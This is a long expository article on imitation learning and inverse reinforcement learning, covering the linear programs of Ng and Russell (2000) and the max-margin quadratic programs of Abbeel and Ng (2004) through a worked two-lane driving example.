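# Imitation learning from linear programs to adversarial training, and what each method assumed about the expert

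## Learning a task from an expert: the setting and its assumptions

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of a person or another program performing it. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a designer assigns a numerical reward to each situation and the program tries out actions, adjusting its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. An imitation learner is given demonstrations instead of a reward. Whoever or whatever produced them is called the expert, even if they are not good at the task. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the part of the field that infers, from behaviour, a reward that would explain it. Between 2000 and 2016, researchers formulated this problem as a linear program, then as a quadratic program, a game, a probability model and finally a contest between two neural networks. Each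 new formulation changed what they had to assume about the expert.

### Why not simply write the reward down

For some tasks, the reward is easy to specify. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw. Nobody has an equally short formula for the reward in cleaning a table or scrambling an egg.

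Driving is the standard example of why a reward is hard to write by hand, and its usual form comes from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward for driving has to put a weight on each of these. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could state the weights with any confidence. A program needs the goal as a function of the positions and speeds of cars, so a goal named in English, such as their suggestion of "personal happiness", is not enough. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) uses the example of merging onto a busy motorway. A reward of +1 for closing the difference in speed with the car ahead,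 and −1 for widening it, makes the merging car match the traffic. This reward leaves out the gap to the car behind, so the designer has to add another term and tune again.

Designers have long done this tuning by hand. *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a NASA report (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965), described engineers trying one performance criterion after another until the resulting system looked good. The real criterion is then the engineer's judgement, and the formula is only a means of adjusting the system. With demonstrations, the designer doesn't have to write the formula. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a route-preference model for Google Maps, which its developers fitted to 110 million trips. It has 360 million parameters, far more than anyone could set by hand, and it improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

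### The model and its vocabulary

Nearly all of this work describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the world moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. An MDP is a tuple $(S, A, P, D, \gamma, R)$ of the states, the actions, the transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, the distribution $D$ of the starting state, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the reward $R$. A reward that arrives one step later is worth $\gamma$ times as much. Imitation learning begins with the same tuple without the reward. Abbeel and Ng write this as MDP\R.

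A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state. The return of a run is its discounted sum of rewards, and the expected return measures how well a policy performs:

$$J(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big].$$

The imitation gap, $J(\pi_E) - J(\pi)$, is the amount by which the learner's policy $\pi$ falls short of the expert's policy $\pi_E$.

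Two summaries of behaviour recur in almost every method. For one of them the designer chooses features of a state, for instance a 1 if the car is in the right lane and a 1 if it has just hit something, and collects them in a vector $\phi(s)$. The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals of these features,

$$\mu(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big].$$

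Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$. Then $J(\pi) = w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, and two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected return for any $w$.

The occupancy measure is finer. It records the expected discounted number of visits to every state-action pair:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\,|\,\pi).$$

Since $J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)R(s,a)$, the occupancy measure fixes the expected return for any reward at all, weighted sum or not. Many authors, among them Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, multiply it by $1-\gamma$ so that the entries add up to 1 and form a probability distribution. Without that factor they add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Adding over actions gives the discounted visits to a state, $x_\pi(s)$, and these obey a bookkeeping rule that Cevher (2025), in *Lecture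 7*, a lecture on imitation learning, states in the scaled form:

$$x_\pi(s') = D(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} P(s'|s,a)\,\rho_\pi(s,a).$$

Visits to a state are the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere.

### Two drivers on a two-lane road

A small MDP illustrates these quantities. Its two states are the left lane L and the right lane R of a road. The actions are stay and switch, and both always work. Every run starts in L. The discount factor is 0.5, so the discounted visits to the two lanes add up to $1/(1-0.5) = 2$.

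One expert is decisive. This driver switches to R at once and stays there, so L gets a single visit at step 0, worth 1, and R gets all the later ones:

$$x(L) = 1, \qquad x(R) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1.$$

The other expert is hesitant. As long as this driver is in L, each step brings a switch with probability 1/2, and once in R the driver stays. The chance of still being in L at step $t$ is $(1/2)^t$ and the discount at that step is also $(1/2)^t$, so

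$$x(L) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \left(\tfrac14\right)^t = \tfrac43, \qquad x(R) = 2 - \tfrac43 = \tfrac23.$$

The bookkeeping rule gives the same answer. After the start, the driver is in L only by choosing to stay there, so $x(L) = 1 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\,x(L)$, which gives $x(L) = 4/3$. With one feature per lane, the pairs (1, 1) and (4/3, 2/3) are also the two drivers' feature expectations. They don't show which driver is better, because the calculation doesn't use a reward.

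### Copying the actions or explaining them

The most direct use of demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning: given a state, predict the expert's action. From a set $\mathcal{D}$ of recorded state-action pairs the learner picks, within some class $\Pi$ of policies, the one that makes the recorded actions most probable,

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi(a|s).$$

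Cevher's early example of cloning is ALVINN, a neural network that steered a road vehicle in 1989. Rawat and Rust point out that cloning doesn't require the expert's actions to be optimal. Cevher introduces it with an optimal expert, but the formula doesn't use that assumption. Cloning's known weakness is that small errors carry the learner into states the expert never visited, where it makes further errors.

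IRL requires assumptions about the expert's motives and competence that cloning can do without. Arora and Doshi define IRL as finding the reward that best explains either the expert's policy or a set of recorded runs, given an MDP without its reward. A reward explains behaviour only together with some account of how the expert gets from rewards to actions, and the simplest account is that the expert maximises expected return. Even with such an account, several rewards may fit the same policy, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes.

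The usual argument for inferring the expert's reward instead of copying its policy is that a reward transfers better to new conditions. If the road surface changes, a copied steering rule may stop working, but the learner can optimise the same reward again on the new surface. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022) makes this argument but also reports a 2013 comparison by Piot, Geist and Pietquin that qualifies it. When rewards were complicated and the dynamics stayed the same, estimating the reward tended to add error, and direct imitation did better. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) did clearly better when rewards were simple or the experimenters disturbed the dynamics.

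Apprenticeship learning falls between cloning and IRL. It seeks a policy that does at least as well as the expert on an unknown reward from a known class. A method may estimate the reward to find such a policy, but it can succeed even if the estimate is wrong.

### Where the inverse question came from

Control engineers asked which rewards make a given policy optimal long before machine learning researchers did. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, took a control law, the engineer's term for a policy, and looked for every performance index under which it is optimal. He obtained a complete analysis for a narrow case: a linear system with constant coefficients, a linear and constant control law, measurable state variables, a single control variable, and a quadratic loss (a loss is a reward with its sign reversed).

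Obermayer and Muckler applied this to people within a year. They took published mathematical models of human operators in tracking tasks, where a person works a control to keep an error on a display small, and computed the quadratic loss that each operator would be minimising. Some of the weights were negative, as if the operator wanted larger errors. Obermayer and Muckler were reluctant to conclude that these operators were not optimal, since an operator who minimises, say, the absolute error might look irrational if only quadratic losses are allowed. The fitted models might also have omitted some quantity to which the operator was responding. When they added one missing variable to one of the models and gave it a moderate weight, they obtained a sensible loss. They had very few data, generally one subject per condition, and called the results inconclusive. In general, an odd inferred reward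 may reflect the expert's behaviour or the analyst's assumptions, and the recordings alone may not be enough to tell which.

Economists came to the same problem through structural estimation, in which they fit a model of a decision-maker's aims to observed choices. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and had to decide each month whether to replace a bus's engine or keep it running. Rust used ten years of monthly records on 104 buses to estimate the costs that would make Zurcher's decisions optimal, including the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down. In a footnote he described this as solving the "inverse" problem.

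Rust treated optimality as a hypothesis to test against the data. He argued that it was plausible because Zurcher had more than twenty years of experience and good reason to keep his job. Rust also allowed Zurcher to act on information missing from the records, so his choices could be optimal even if they looked partly random to someone who had only the records. Kang proves that, under the standard assumptions about that hidden information, Rust's model gives the same choice probabilities as a model that machine learning researchers later built on quite different grounds.

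Inverse reinforcement learning owes its name and its agenda in machine learning to Stuart Russell, who in 1998 proposed inferring the reward that an agent optimises. Adams and colleagues list the three inputs he specified: the agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of the information reaching the agent, and a model of the environment. Russell had in mind models of human and animal behaviour as well as robots, but he offered no algorithm. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented the first ones.

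### Four questions to put to any method

Methods differ in how good they assume the expert to be. Ng and Russell define their problem for observed behaviour that is optimal. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise a reward. A method may also assume that the expert errs in a known pattern, or assume nothing about how good the expert is. This choice matters in practice because imperfect experts introduce their own errors into the data. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) reports that researchers increasingly recognise this problem.

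It is hard to avoid restricting the form of the reward. Obermayer and Muckler remarked that even an unstable control system counts as optimal if the loss can be chosen freely. The most common restriction is to make the reward a weighted sum of known features, with a bound on the size of the weights. How restrictive this is depends on the features. The sum can represent any reward if every state-action pair has its own feature, as Abbeel and Ng note, but using five or six hand-picked features makes strong assumptions about what drivers care about. Later methods replace the sum with a neural network.

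Methods differ in what they assume the learner observes. At most, it sees the expert's whole policy, which gives the action for every state, including those the expert never reaches. Recorded runs are far easier to obtain, but they may not include the actions. A video of a car, for example, shows where it went but not what the driver did with the pedals. Such a recording is enough for Abbeel and Ng's method, which needs only the sequence of states. Methods also differ in what the learner must know about the world. Cloning can work without any such knowledge, but a method that has to work out where a new policy would lead needs the transition probabilities, or at least a simulator or the real environment to practise in. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the performance guarantees depend on the expert and the learner having the same information. This condition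 fails if, for example, a driver brakes at the sound of a siren and the learner has only a camera.

Imitation learning methods typically guarantee a bound on the imitation gap, $J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_E) - \epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$. This bound is relative to the expert, so a learner that matches a poor driver satisfies it. More ambitious methods aim to outperform the expert or to recover the expert's actual reward.

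The learner normally never sees the expert's return, so any such guarantee must be made without it. In the data set that Kang describes, each entry contains a state, an action and the next state, but no reward. If the true reward has weights $w^*$, the imitation gap is $w^*\cdot(\mu(\pi_E) - \mu(\pi))$. The learner can estimate $\mu(\pi_E) - \mu(\pi)$ from behaviour, but $w^*$ is unknown, so the learner must either infer the weights or bound the gap for every set of weights that the method allows.

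Researchers, like the learner, may have no reward function to measure performance with. Abbeel and Ng tested their method in a driving simulator, on demonstrations of two minutes each. No true reward existed for this task, so they could not report how well the learned policies performed and compared feature expectations instead. For the most careful driving style, the expert and the learner each spent about 60 per cent of their discounted time in the right lane, and collisions were at or near zero for both. They could report performance only in separate grid-world experiments, where they had made up the reward and hidden it from the learner.

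## The linear programs of 2000: an expert who always acts optimally

Ng and Russell began with the easiest form of the inverse problem. The learner knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the expert's action in every state, and the expert's policy is exactly optimal for a reward that the learner cannot see. Even then, many rewards fit the behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. They gave three algorithms that each select a reward by solving a linear program, which means maximising a linear function of some unknowns subject to linear inequalities. Standard software can do this efficiently.

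### Which rewards make a policy optimal

Suppose there are $N$ states, the reward depends only on the state, and the expert always takes the same action $\pi(s)$ in state $s$. The rewards then form a vector $\mathbf{r}$ with $N$ entries. The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected return of a run that starts there and follows $\pi$. It equals the reward in that state plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next. This is the Bellman equation, and for all states at once it reads

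$$V^\pi = \mathbf{r} + \gamma P_\pi V^\pi, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V^\pi = (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}\mathbf{r}.$$

Row $s$ of the matrix $P_\pi$ holds the transition probabilities for the expert's action in $s$. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) expands the inverse $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$ as the sum $I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots$. Each entry of this sum is therefore a discounted count of visits to one state by a run that starts in another, as $x(L)$ and $x(R)$ were for the two drivers.

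A policy is optimal exactly when no change of action in any single state would help. If the expert takes some other action $a$ in state $s$ and then goes back to following $\pi$, the run is worth $R(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V^\pi(s')$. The lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Oh shows how the comparison simplifies. The expert collects $R(s)$ whichever action they take, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant, so both cancel. What remains is the condition that the expert's action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to: $P_\pi V^\pi \ge P_a V^\pi$, where $P_a$ is the transition matrix for always taking action $a$. Substituting the formula for $V^\pi$ gives

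$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}\,\mathbf{r} \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{for every action } a.$$

A reward makes $\pi$ optimal if and only if it satisfies these inequalities. There is one inequality for each state and each alternative action. The learner is given the matrices and the discount factor, so only the rewards are unknown, and they enter linearly.

The decisive driver switches to the right lane at once and stays there. Let $r_L$ and $r_R$ be the rewards for the left and right lanes. With a discount factor of 0.5, a run that starts in the right lane has a value of $2r_R$, and one that starts in the left lane has a value of $r_L + r_R$. In either lane, the alternative to the driver's action leads to the left lane, so both inequalities reduce to $2r_R - (r_L + r_R) \ge 0$, or $r_R \ge r_L$. The learner can conclude that the right lane's reward is at least as high as the left lane's, but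 it can't tell how large the difference is.

### Too many rewards fit

The zero reward satisfies the inequality for every policy because it makes all behaviour equally good. Juneja (2020) notes that the same is true of any constant reward. Multiplying a reward by 5 doesn't change which behaviour is optimal either, and Martin lists this among the formulation's problems in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the reward may also depend on the next state $s'$, even more rewards fit the same policy. In *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, Cevher shows that adding $\gamma\psi(s') - \psi(s)$ to the reward, where $\psi$ is any function of the state, leaves an optimal policy optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch later worked out what further observations would narrow the choice of reward.

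In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the 2000 paper, Vaidyanath explains that requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one isn't enough, because it rules out the zero reward but still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero. For example, the decisive driver's policy is the only optimal one even if the reward for the right lane is a millionth higher than for the left.

Some policies are optimal only under constant rewards. Suppose a driver changes lanes at every step. Leaving the left lane is optimal only if starting in the right lane is worth at least as much as starting in the left, and leaving the right lane is optimal only if the reverse holds, so the two lanes must have the same reward. Komanduru and Honorio's geometric classification of inverse problems includes a class in which only the zero reward fits, but that class is empty because a constant reward always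 fits. The driver belongs to the worst class that can occur, where the learner sees the whole policy and the policy is optimal for some reward, but the inequality still gives no reason to prefer one lane to the other.

### Choosing one reward by linear programming

Ng and Russell broke the ties with heuristics. They reasoned that a good explanation should make the expert's action clearly better than the alternatives. In each state they took the gap between the expert's action and the next-best one, and they looked for the reward with the largest total gap. Doubling all the rewards doubles every gap, so the total has no maximum unless the rewards have a limit, and they required $|R(s)| \le R_{\max}$. They also regarded small rewards as simpler, and subtracted the sum of the absolute rewards multiplied by a penalty weight $\lambda$. Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*,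 compares this penalty to regularisation in supervised learning; it encourages a reward that is non-zero in only a few states. With $P_\pi(s)$ and $P_a(s)$ for row $s$ of the two matrices, the problem is to maximise

$$\sum_{s}\;\min_{a\ne\pi(s)}\Big\{\big(P_\pi(s)-P_a(s)\big)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}\mathbf{r}\Big\} \;-\; \lambda\sum_s |R(s)|$$

subject to the optimality inequality and the bound $R_{\max}$.

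Juneja asks how this can be a linear program when its objective has a minimum nested inside a maximum. The answer is a standard device: give every state two extra unknowns, $t_s$ for its gap and $u_s$ for the size of its reward. The problem becomes

$$\max\;\sum_s (t_s - \lambda u_s)$$

subject to

$$\big(P_\pi(s)-P_a(s)\big)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}\mathbf{r} \;\ge\; t_s \;\ge\; 0 \;\;\text{for all } a\ne\pi(s), \qquad -u_s \le R(s) \le u_s \le R_{\max}.$$

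Maximising raises $t_s$ to the smallest gap in that state, and any positive $\lambda$ lowers $u_s$ to $|R(s)|$. The solution is the same as before, and every expression is now linear.

For the decisive driver with rewards between −1 and 1, the gap is $r_R - r_L$ in each of the two lanes, so the objective is

$$2(r_R - r_L) - \lambda(|r_L| + |r_R|).$$

Raising the right lane's reward above zero by $x$ adds $2x$ to the gaps and $\lambda x$ to the penalty. Lowering the left lane's reward below zero by $x$ has the same effect. When $\lambda$ is below 2, the program therefore moves both rewards to their bounds, returning +1 for the right lane and −1 for the left. Above 2 it returns zero for both. At exactly 2 these two answers tie, along with everything between them. The threshold depends on how the gap is measured. Cevher uses the difference in long-run value, which contains an extra factor of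 $\gamma$ and puts the threshold at 1. Vaidyanath reports that Ng and Russell claimed a threshold of this kind exists in general, so that the best penalty weight lies just below it.

The answer of +1 and −1 is the same for a driver who slightly prefers the right lane and for one who strongly dislikes the left. With two lanes this does no harm, since every reward that puts the right lane above the left leads to the same driving. It starts to matter when the road also has a middle lane. If the driver can move to any lane in one step and always goes to the right lane, the next-best action is to go to whichever of the other two lanes has the higher reward. Lowering only the other lane's reward doesn't widen the gap between the best and next-best actions, so the program gives the left and middle lanes the same reward. Both get −1 if $\lambda$ is below 1.5, and both get 0 if it is between 1.5 and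 3, while the right lane gets +1 throughout.

If roadworks close the right lane, a learner that optimises this reward has no reason to choose the middle lane over the left one, although the driver may strongly prefer one of them. The driver never had to choose between those two lanes, so the demonstrations don't show this preference, and the inferred reward fails to transfer to the new conditions.

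### Features in place of a table

A table with one reward per state is out of the question when the state is, say, the position and speed of a car, because there are infinitely many such states. For these problems Ng and Russell made the reward a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$, with each weight between −1 and 1. The value of a state is then a weighted sum too,

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_i w_i V^\pi_i(s),$$

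where $V^\pi_i(s)$ is what the value would be if feature $i$ alone were the reward. The learner can work out each $V^\pi_i$ for the expert's policy before it knows any weights, and the optimality inequality stays linear in $w$.

An infinite state space brings infinitely many inequalities, so Ng and Russell imposed them only on a finite sample of states $S_0$. They also had to allow for the possibility that no worthwhile combination of the chosen features makes the expert optimal. Parr (2024), in the lecture *Learning From Observing Behavior*, gives this as the reason for replacing the strict requirement with a soft penalty. The algorithm maximises

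$$\sum_{s\in S_0}\min_{a\ne\pi(s)} p\Big(E_{s'\sim P(\cdot|s,\pi(s))}[V^\pi(s')] - E_{s'\sim P(\cdot|s,a)}[V^\pi(s')]\Big),$$

where $p(x) = x$ when $x$ is zero or more and $p(x) = 2x$ when $x$ is negative. A state in which some other action looks better than the expert's counts double against the reward. Because $p(x)$ is simply the smaller of $x$ and $2x$, the device with extra unknowns works again and the problem is still a linear program.

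With this softening, the recovered reward may make the expert's action a mistake in some of the sampled states. States outside the sample remain unchecked. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, characterised the full set of solutions for continuous problems using occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy visits each state and action. In 2008, linear programs over these measures had also become a way to find the learner's policy itself.

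### Recorded runs and a growing list of policies

Ng and Russell's remaining algorithm needs only a finite set of recorded runs, which they regarded as the more realistic case. The reward is again a weighted sum of features. The learner averages the discounted feature totals over the expert's runs to estimate the expert's feature expectations $\mu(\pi_E)$. For any other policy, it generates runs in a simulator and averages them the same way. As Vaidyanath points out, the learner must be able to simulate any policy and find an optimal policy for any reward, but it doesn't need an explicit table of transition probabilities.

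The algorithm starts with one randomly chosen policy $\pi_1$ and looks for weights under which the expert beats it. It then finds the policy that is optimal for those weights, adds it to the list, and looks for new weights under which the expert does better than every policy on the list. With $k$ policies on the list, the linear program is

$$\max_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k} p\big(w\cdot\mu(\pi_E) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_i)\big), \qquad |w_j|\le 1,$$

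with estimates in place of the true feature expectations. Each new policy is the best reply to the current guess at the reward, and so it exposes any guess under which the expert would have been foolish to drive as they did.

With one feature per lane, the decisive driver's feature expectations are (1, 1). Suppose the random starting policy never leaves the left lane, so its feature expectations are (2, 0). The difference in value is $w_R - w_L$, and the program sets $w_R = 1$ and $w_L = -1$. The optimal policy for those weights is to switch at once and stay in the right lane. This is the driver's policy, so the difference is now zero and the search can stop after one round.

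Larger problems need many rounds, and each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. Ng and Russell let the user decide when the result is good enough. Parr calls the algorithm "not very practical/efficient" but an important first step. Later methods used the same loop of guessing a reward, solving for a policy and comparing feature totals.

### Tests on problems with a known answer

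Ng and Russell tested the algorithms on small problems for which they knew the true reward. Shaz-5 describes and repeats these experiments in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public code repository. The simplest uses a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the lower left corner and heads for the upper right, where the run ends. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30 per cent of the time it moves in a random direction. Only one square has a reward, and the learner has to find it from the policy and the dynamics. In the original results, which Alexander reproduces, the estimated reward becomes simpler as the penalty weight increases. In Shaz-5's repetition, the reward inferred from a trained agent's policy came close to the true one.

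Ng and Russell tested the version with features on the mountain-car task. A car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill but lacks the power to drive straight up, so it must rock back and forth to gather speed. The true reward is −1 for each step until the car arrives, without discounting. The inferred reward depended only on the car's position and was a weighted sum of 26 evenly spaced bell-shaped features. Ng and Russell modelled the dynamics on a 120-by-120 grid of positions and speeds, and used 5,000 states in the linear program. Shaz-5 reports that the inferred reward captures the structure of the true one.

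"Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tests the algorithm that uses recorded runs on a continuous version of the grid, a square with sides of length 1. Each action moves the agent 0.2 in the chosen direction, plus some noise. The reward is 1 inside a small square in the upper right corner and 0 elsewhere, and entering that corner doesn't end the run. The features are again bell-shaped, now in two dimensions. The paper calls the solutions reasonable but gives no error figure.

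These problems suit the method. The true reward in the five-by-five grid is zero in every square but one, and the penalty on absolute size pushes the program towards rewards that are mostly zero. The demonstrations came from agents solving the task for a known reward, so they had little of the inconsistency a human driver would show. The tests are evidence that the heuristics can pick a sensible reward out of a very large set when the expert is optimal, but they don't show what happens when the expert isn't.

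### A driver who hesitates

Assuming that the expert is optimal restricts which rewards can explain the hesitant driver, who leaves the left lane with probability 1/2 at each step. A policy that mixes two actions is optimal only if both actions are optimal, since otherwise the driver would do better by always taking the better one. The left and right lanes must therefore have the same value for this driver. By the earlier visit counts, a run from the left lane is worth $\tfrac43 r_L + \tfrac23 r_R$, and a run from the right lane is worth $2r_R$. These are equal only if $r_L = r_R$.

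Only constant rewards remain, and any positive penalty weight makes the program choose the smallest of them, zero. A driver who lingers in the left lane one time in a hundred forces the same equality as one who lingers half the time, so a single slip changes the inferred reward from a clear preference for the right lane to complete indifference.

Suppose this driver does want to be in the right lane, with a true reward of 1 there and 0 in the left. Hesitating reduces their return by a third, to 2/3 from the decisive driver's 1. They still move right and stay there, which most observers would take as a sign that they prefer that lane. A learner that assumes optimality has to conclude from the delay that they have no preference between the lanes.

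The softened objective for recorded runs still doesn't identify the hesitant driver's reward. The driver's feature expectations are (4/3, 2/3). Suppose the list contains two policies, one that never leaves the left lane and one that switches at once, and let $d = w_R - w_L$. The driver scores $\tfrac23 d$ more than the first policy and $\tfrac13 d$ less than the second. When $d$ is positive, the objective doubles the shortfall, so the two terms cancel. Every reward from indifference to the strongest possible preference for the right lane therefore scores zero.

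Alexander notes that Ng and Russell named suboptimal actions as an important problem for further research. In Vaidyanath's account, one of their ideas for behaviour that is far from optimal overall was to look for rewards that explain it consistently within particular regions of the state space.

### What the method requires and what it promises

All three algorithms assume that the expert is exactly optimal. The softened constraints tolerate some violations, but Ng and Russell had no model of how an expert goes wrong. The reward must be a function of the state, either a table of bounded values or a weighted sum of features that the designer supplies. Two of the algorithms require the expert's full policy and the transition probabilities. The third uses recorded runs instead of the policy and a simulator instead of the probabilities.

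The linear programs don't guarantee how well the learner will perform. With exact transition probabilities, the tabular program does guarantee that the expert's policy is optimal under the reward it returns. In practice, though, a learner often has to estimate the probabilities from data, and then this guarantee can fail. Komanduru and Honorio wrote in 2019 that no earlier method came with a proof that the expert's policy remains optimal when the probabilities are estimated. Their program finds the smallest reward that gives the expert's action a gap of at least 1 over every alternative in every state. If a reward with such gaps exists, the program provably returns one that makes the expert's policy optimal under the true probabilities, given enough samples. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the smallest gap that rewards of a fixed total size can achieve.

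They compared the two programs on randomly generated MDPs, thirty with five states and five actions and thirty with seven of each. Given enough samples, their program succeeded in almost all trials, while the program from 2000 succeeded far less often. This is probably because Ng and Russell maximised the total gap, which can leave the gap near zero in some states. In those states, a small error in the estimated probabilities is enough to make another action look better.

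Success in this test is still weak evidence that the imitation gap is small. A reward that makes the expert's policy optimal can make other policies optimal too, and a learner that adopts one of those may do badly on the expert's true reward.

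## The quadratic programs of 2004 and 2006: an expert who may fall short

Ng and Russell's linear programs search for the reward that the expert is maximising, and a single mistake by the expert can change the answer completely. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng sought only a policy that performs about as well as the expert on the unknown true reward, without trying to identify that reward. This allowed them to assume an expert who tries to maximise a reward "without necessarily succeeding". Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, still looked for a reward, but they allowed demonstrations to be suboptimal, with a penalty. Both methods solve quadratic programs, which add squared terms to the linear ones.

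### Matching features is enough

Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R^*(s) = w^*\cdot\phi(s)$. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so rewards lie between −1 and 1. The expert's expected return is $w^*\cdot\mu(\pi_E)$.

Suppose the learner finds a policy $\pi$ whose feature expectations are within a Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's. Then for any allowed weights $w$,

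$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)| \;\le\; \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\|_2 \;\le\; \epsilon.$$

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because the Euclidean length of a vector, $\|w\|_2$, is never more than the sum of its absolute entries, which is at most 1 here. The learner's return is therefore within $\epsilon$ of the expert's for every reward in the class, including the true one, which the learner never has to identify. The argument doesn't require the expert to perform well, but a policy that matches a poor expert this closely can't do much better than that expert.

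Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe matching the expert's feature counts as both necessary and sufficient for performing as well as the expert. A learner that collects less of some feature than the expert does will score lower than the expert under a reward that gives positive weight to that feature alone, and a learner that collects more will score lower if that weight is negative.

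If the designer's features don't capture the true reward exactly, the guarantee weakens gradually. The learner's additional shortfall is at most proportional to the largest error the weighted sum makes in any state.

### The max-margin loop

To find a matching policy, Abbeel and Ng use a loop much like the one Ng and Russell had proposed for recorded runs. In each round the learner looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy $\pi_j$ found so far by the widest margin $t$:

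$$\max_{w,\,t}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\mu(\pi_E) \ge w\cdot\mu(\pi_j) + t \;\text{ for every } j, \qquad \|w\|_2 \le 1.$$

The optimal policy for these weights then joins the list, as before, and the loop stops when $t$ is no larger than $\epsilon$.

Ng and Russell added up the expert's leads over all the listed policies. The 2004 program uses only the smallest lead, so a large lead over a poor early policy can't make up for a narrow one over a good later policy. Ng and Russell also kept each weight between −1 and 1, which takes only linear constraints. The 2004 program instead limits the Euclidean length of the weights, $w_1^2 + \dots + w_k^2 \le 1$. This constraint is quadratic, so the problem is no longer a linear program.

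Each policy's feature expectations are a point, and the weighted averages of the points found so far form a region. Under the new limit, the largest margin $t$ equals the Euclidean distance from the expert's point to the nearest point in that region. A small $t$ therefore means that some weighted average of the policies already found nearly matches the expert.

The same calculation appears in support vector machines, classifiers that separate two groups of points with the widest possible gap. Here the expert's feature expectations form one group and those of the listed policies form the other. Abbeel and Ng point out that an off-the-shelf support vector machine solver will therefore find the weights.

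When the loop stops, the list contains, for every allowed $w$, at least one policy that comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert. Which one depends on $w$, and the learner doesn't know $w^*$. Abbeel and Ng offer two solutions. The designer can look through the policies and pick one that behaves acceptably; with $k$ features, a list of $k+1$ policies is enough. Alternatively, a second quadratic program finds the weighted average of the policies' points that is closest to the expert's point. The learner then draws one policy at the start of each run, using those weights as probabilities, and follows it to the end.

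### The hesitant driver as a mixture

The hesitant driver leaves the left lane with probability 1/2 at each step and has feature expectations of (4/3, 2/3), with the left lane first. Suppose the loop starts with the policy that never leaves the left lane, which has feature expectations of (2, 0). Subtracting these from the expert's gives (−2/3, 2/3), so the best weights are about −0.71 for the left lane and +0.71 for the right. The optimal policy for these weights switches at once and stays in the right lane, which gives feature expectations of (1, 1).

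The driver's point now lies on the line between the two policies:

$$\tfrac13\,(2,0) + \tfrac23\,(1,1) = \left(\tfrac43, \tfrac23\right).$$

No weights can make the driver beat both policies, so the margin is zero and the loop stops. The learner stays in the left lane for the whole run with probability 1/3 and switches to the right lane at once with probability 2/3. If the right lane is worth 1 and the left lane 0, these two policies earn 0 and 1. The learner therefore earns 2/3 on average, the same as the hesitant driver, and the two would match for any other lane rewards.

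Neither policy behaves like the driver, who always waits for a random time and then moves over. In a third of its runs, the learner never reaches the right lane. The guarantee covers the average over runs, so a user who gets only one run may see behavior quite unlike the demonstration.

The weights from the final round are also uninformative. The driver can do at least as well as both policies only if the two lanes have equal weights. The linear programs of 2000 also produced this indifference between lanes. Setting both weights to zero solves the program just as well. This isn't a failure for Abbeel and Ng, because the policies collected by then already reproduce the driver's return.

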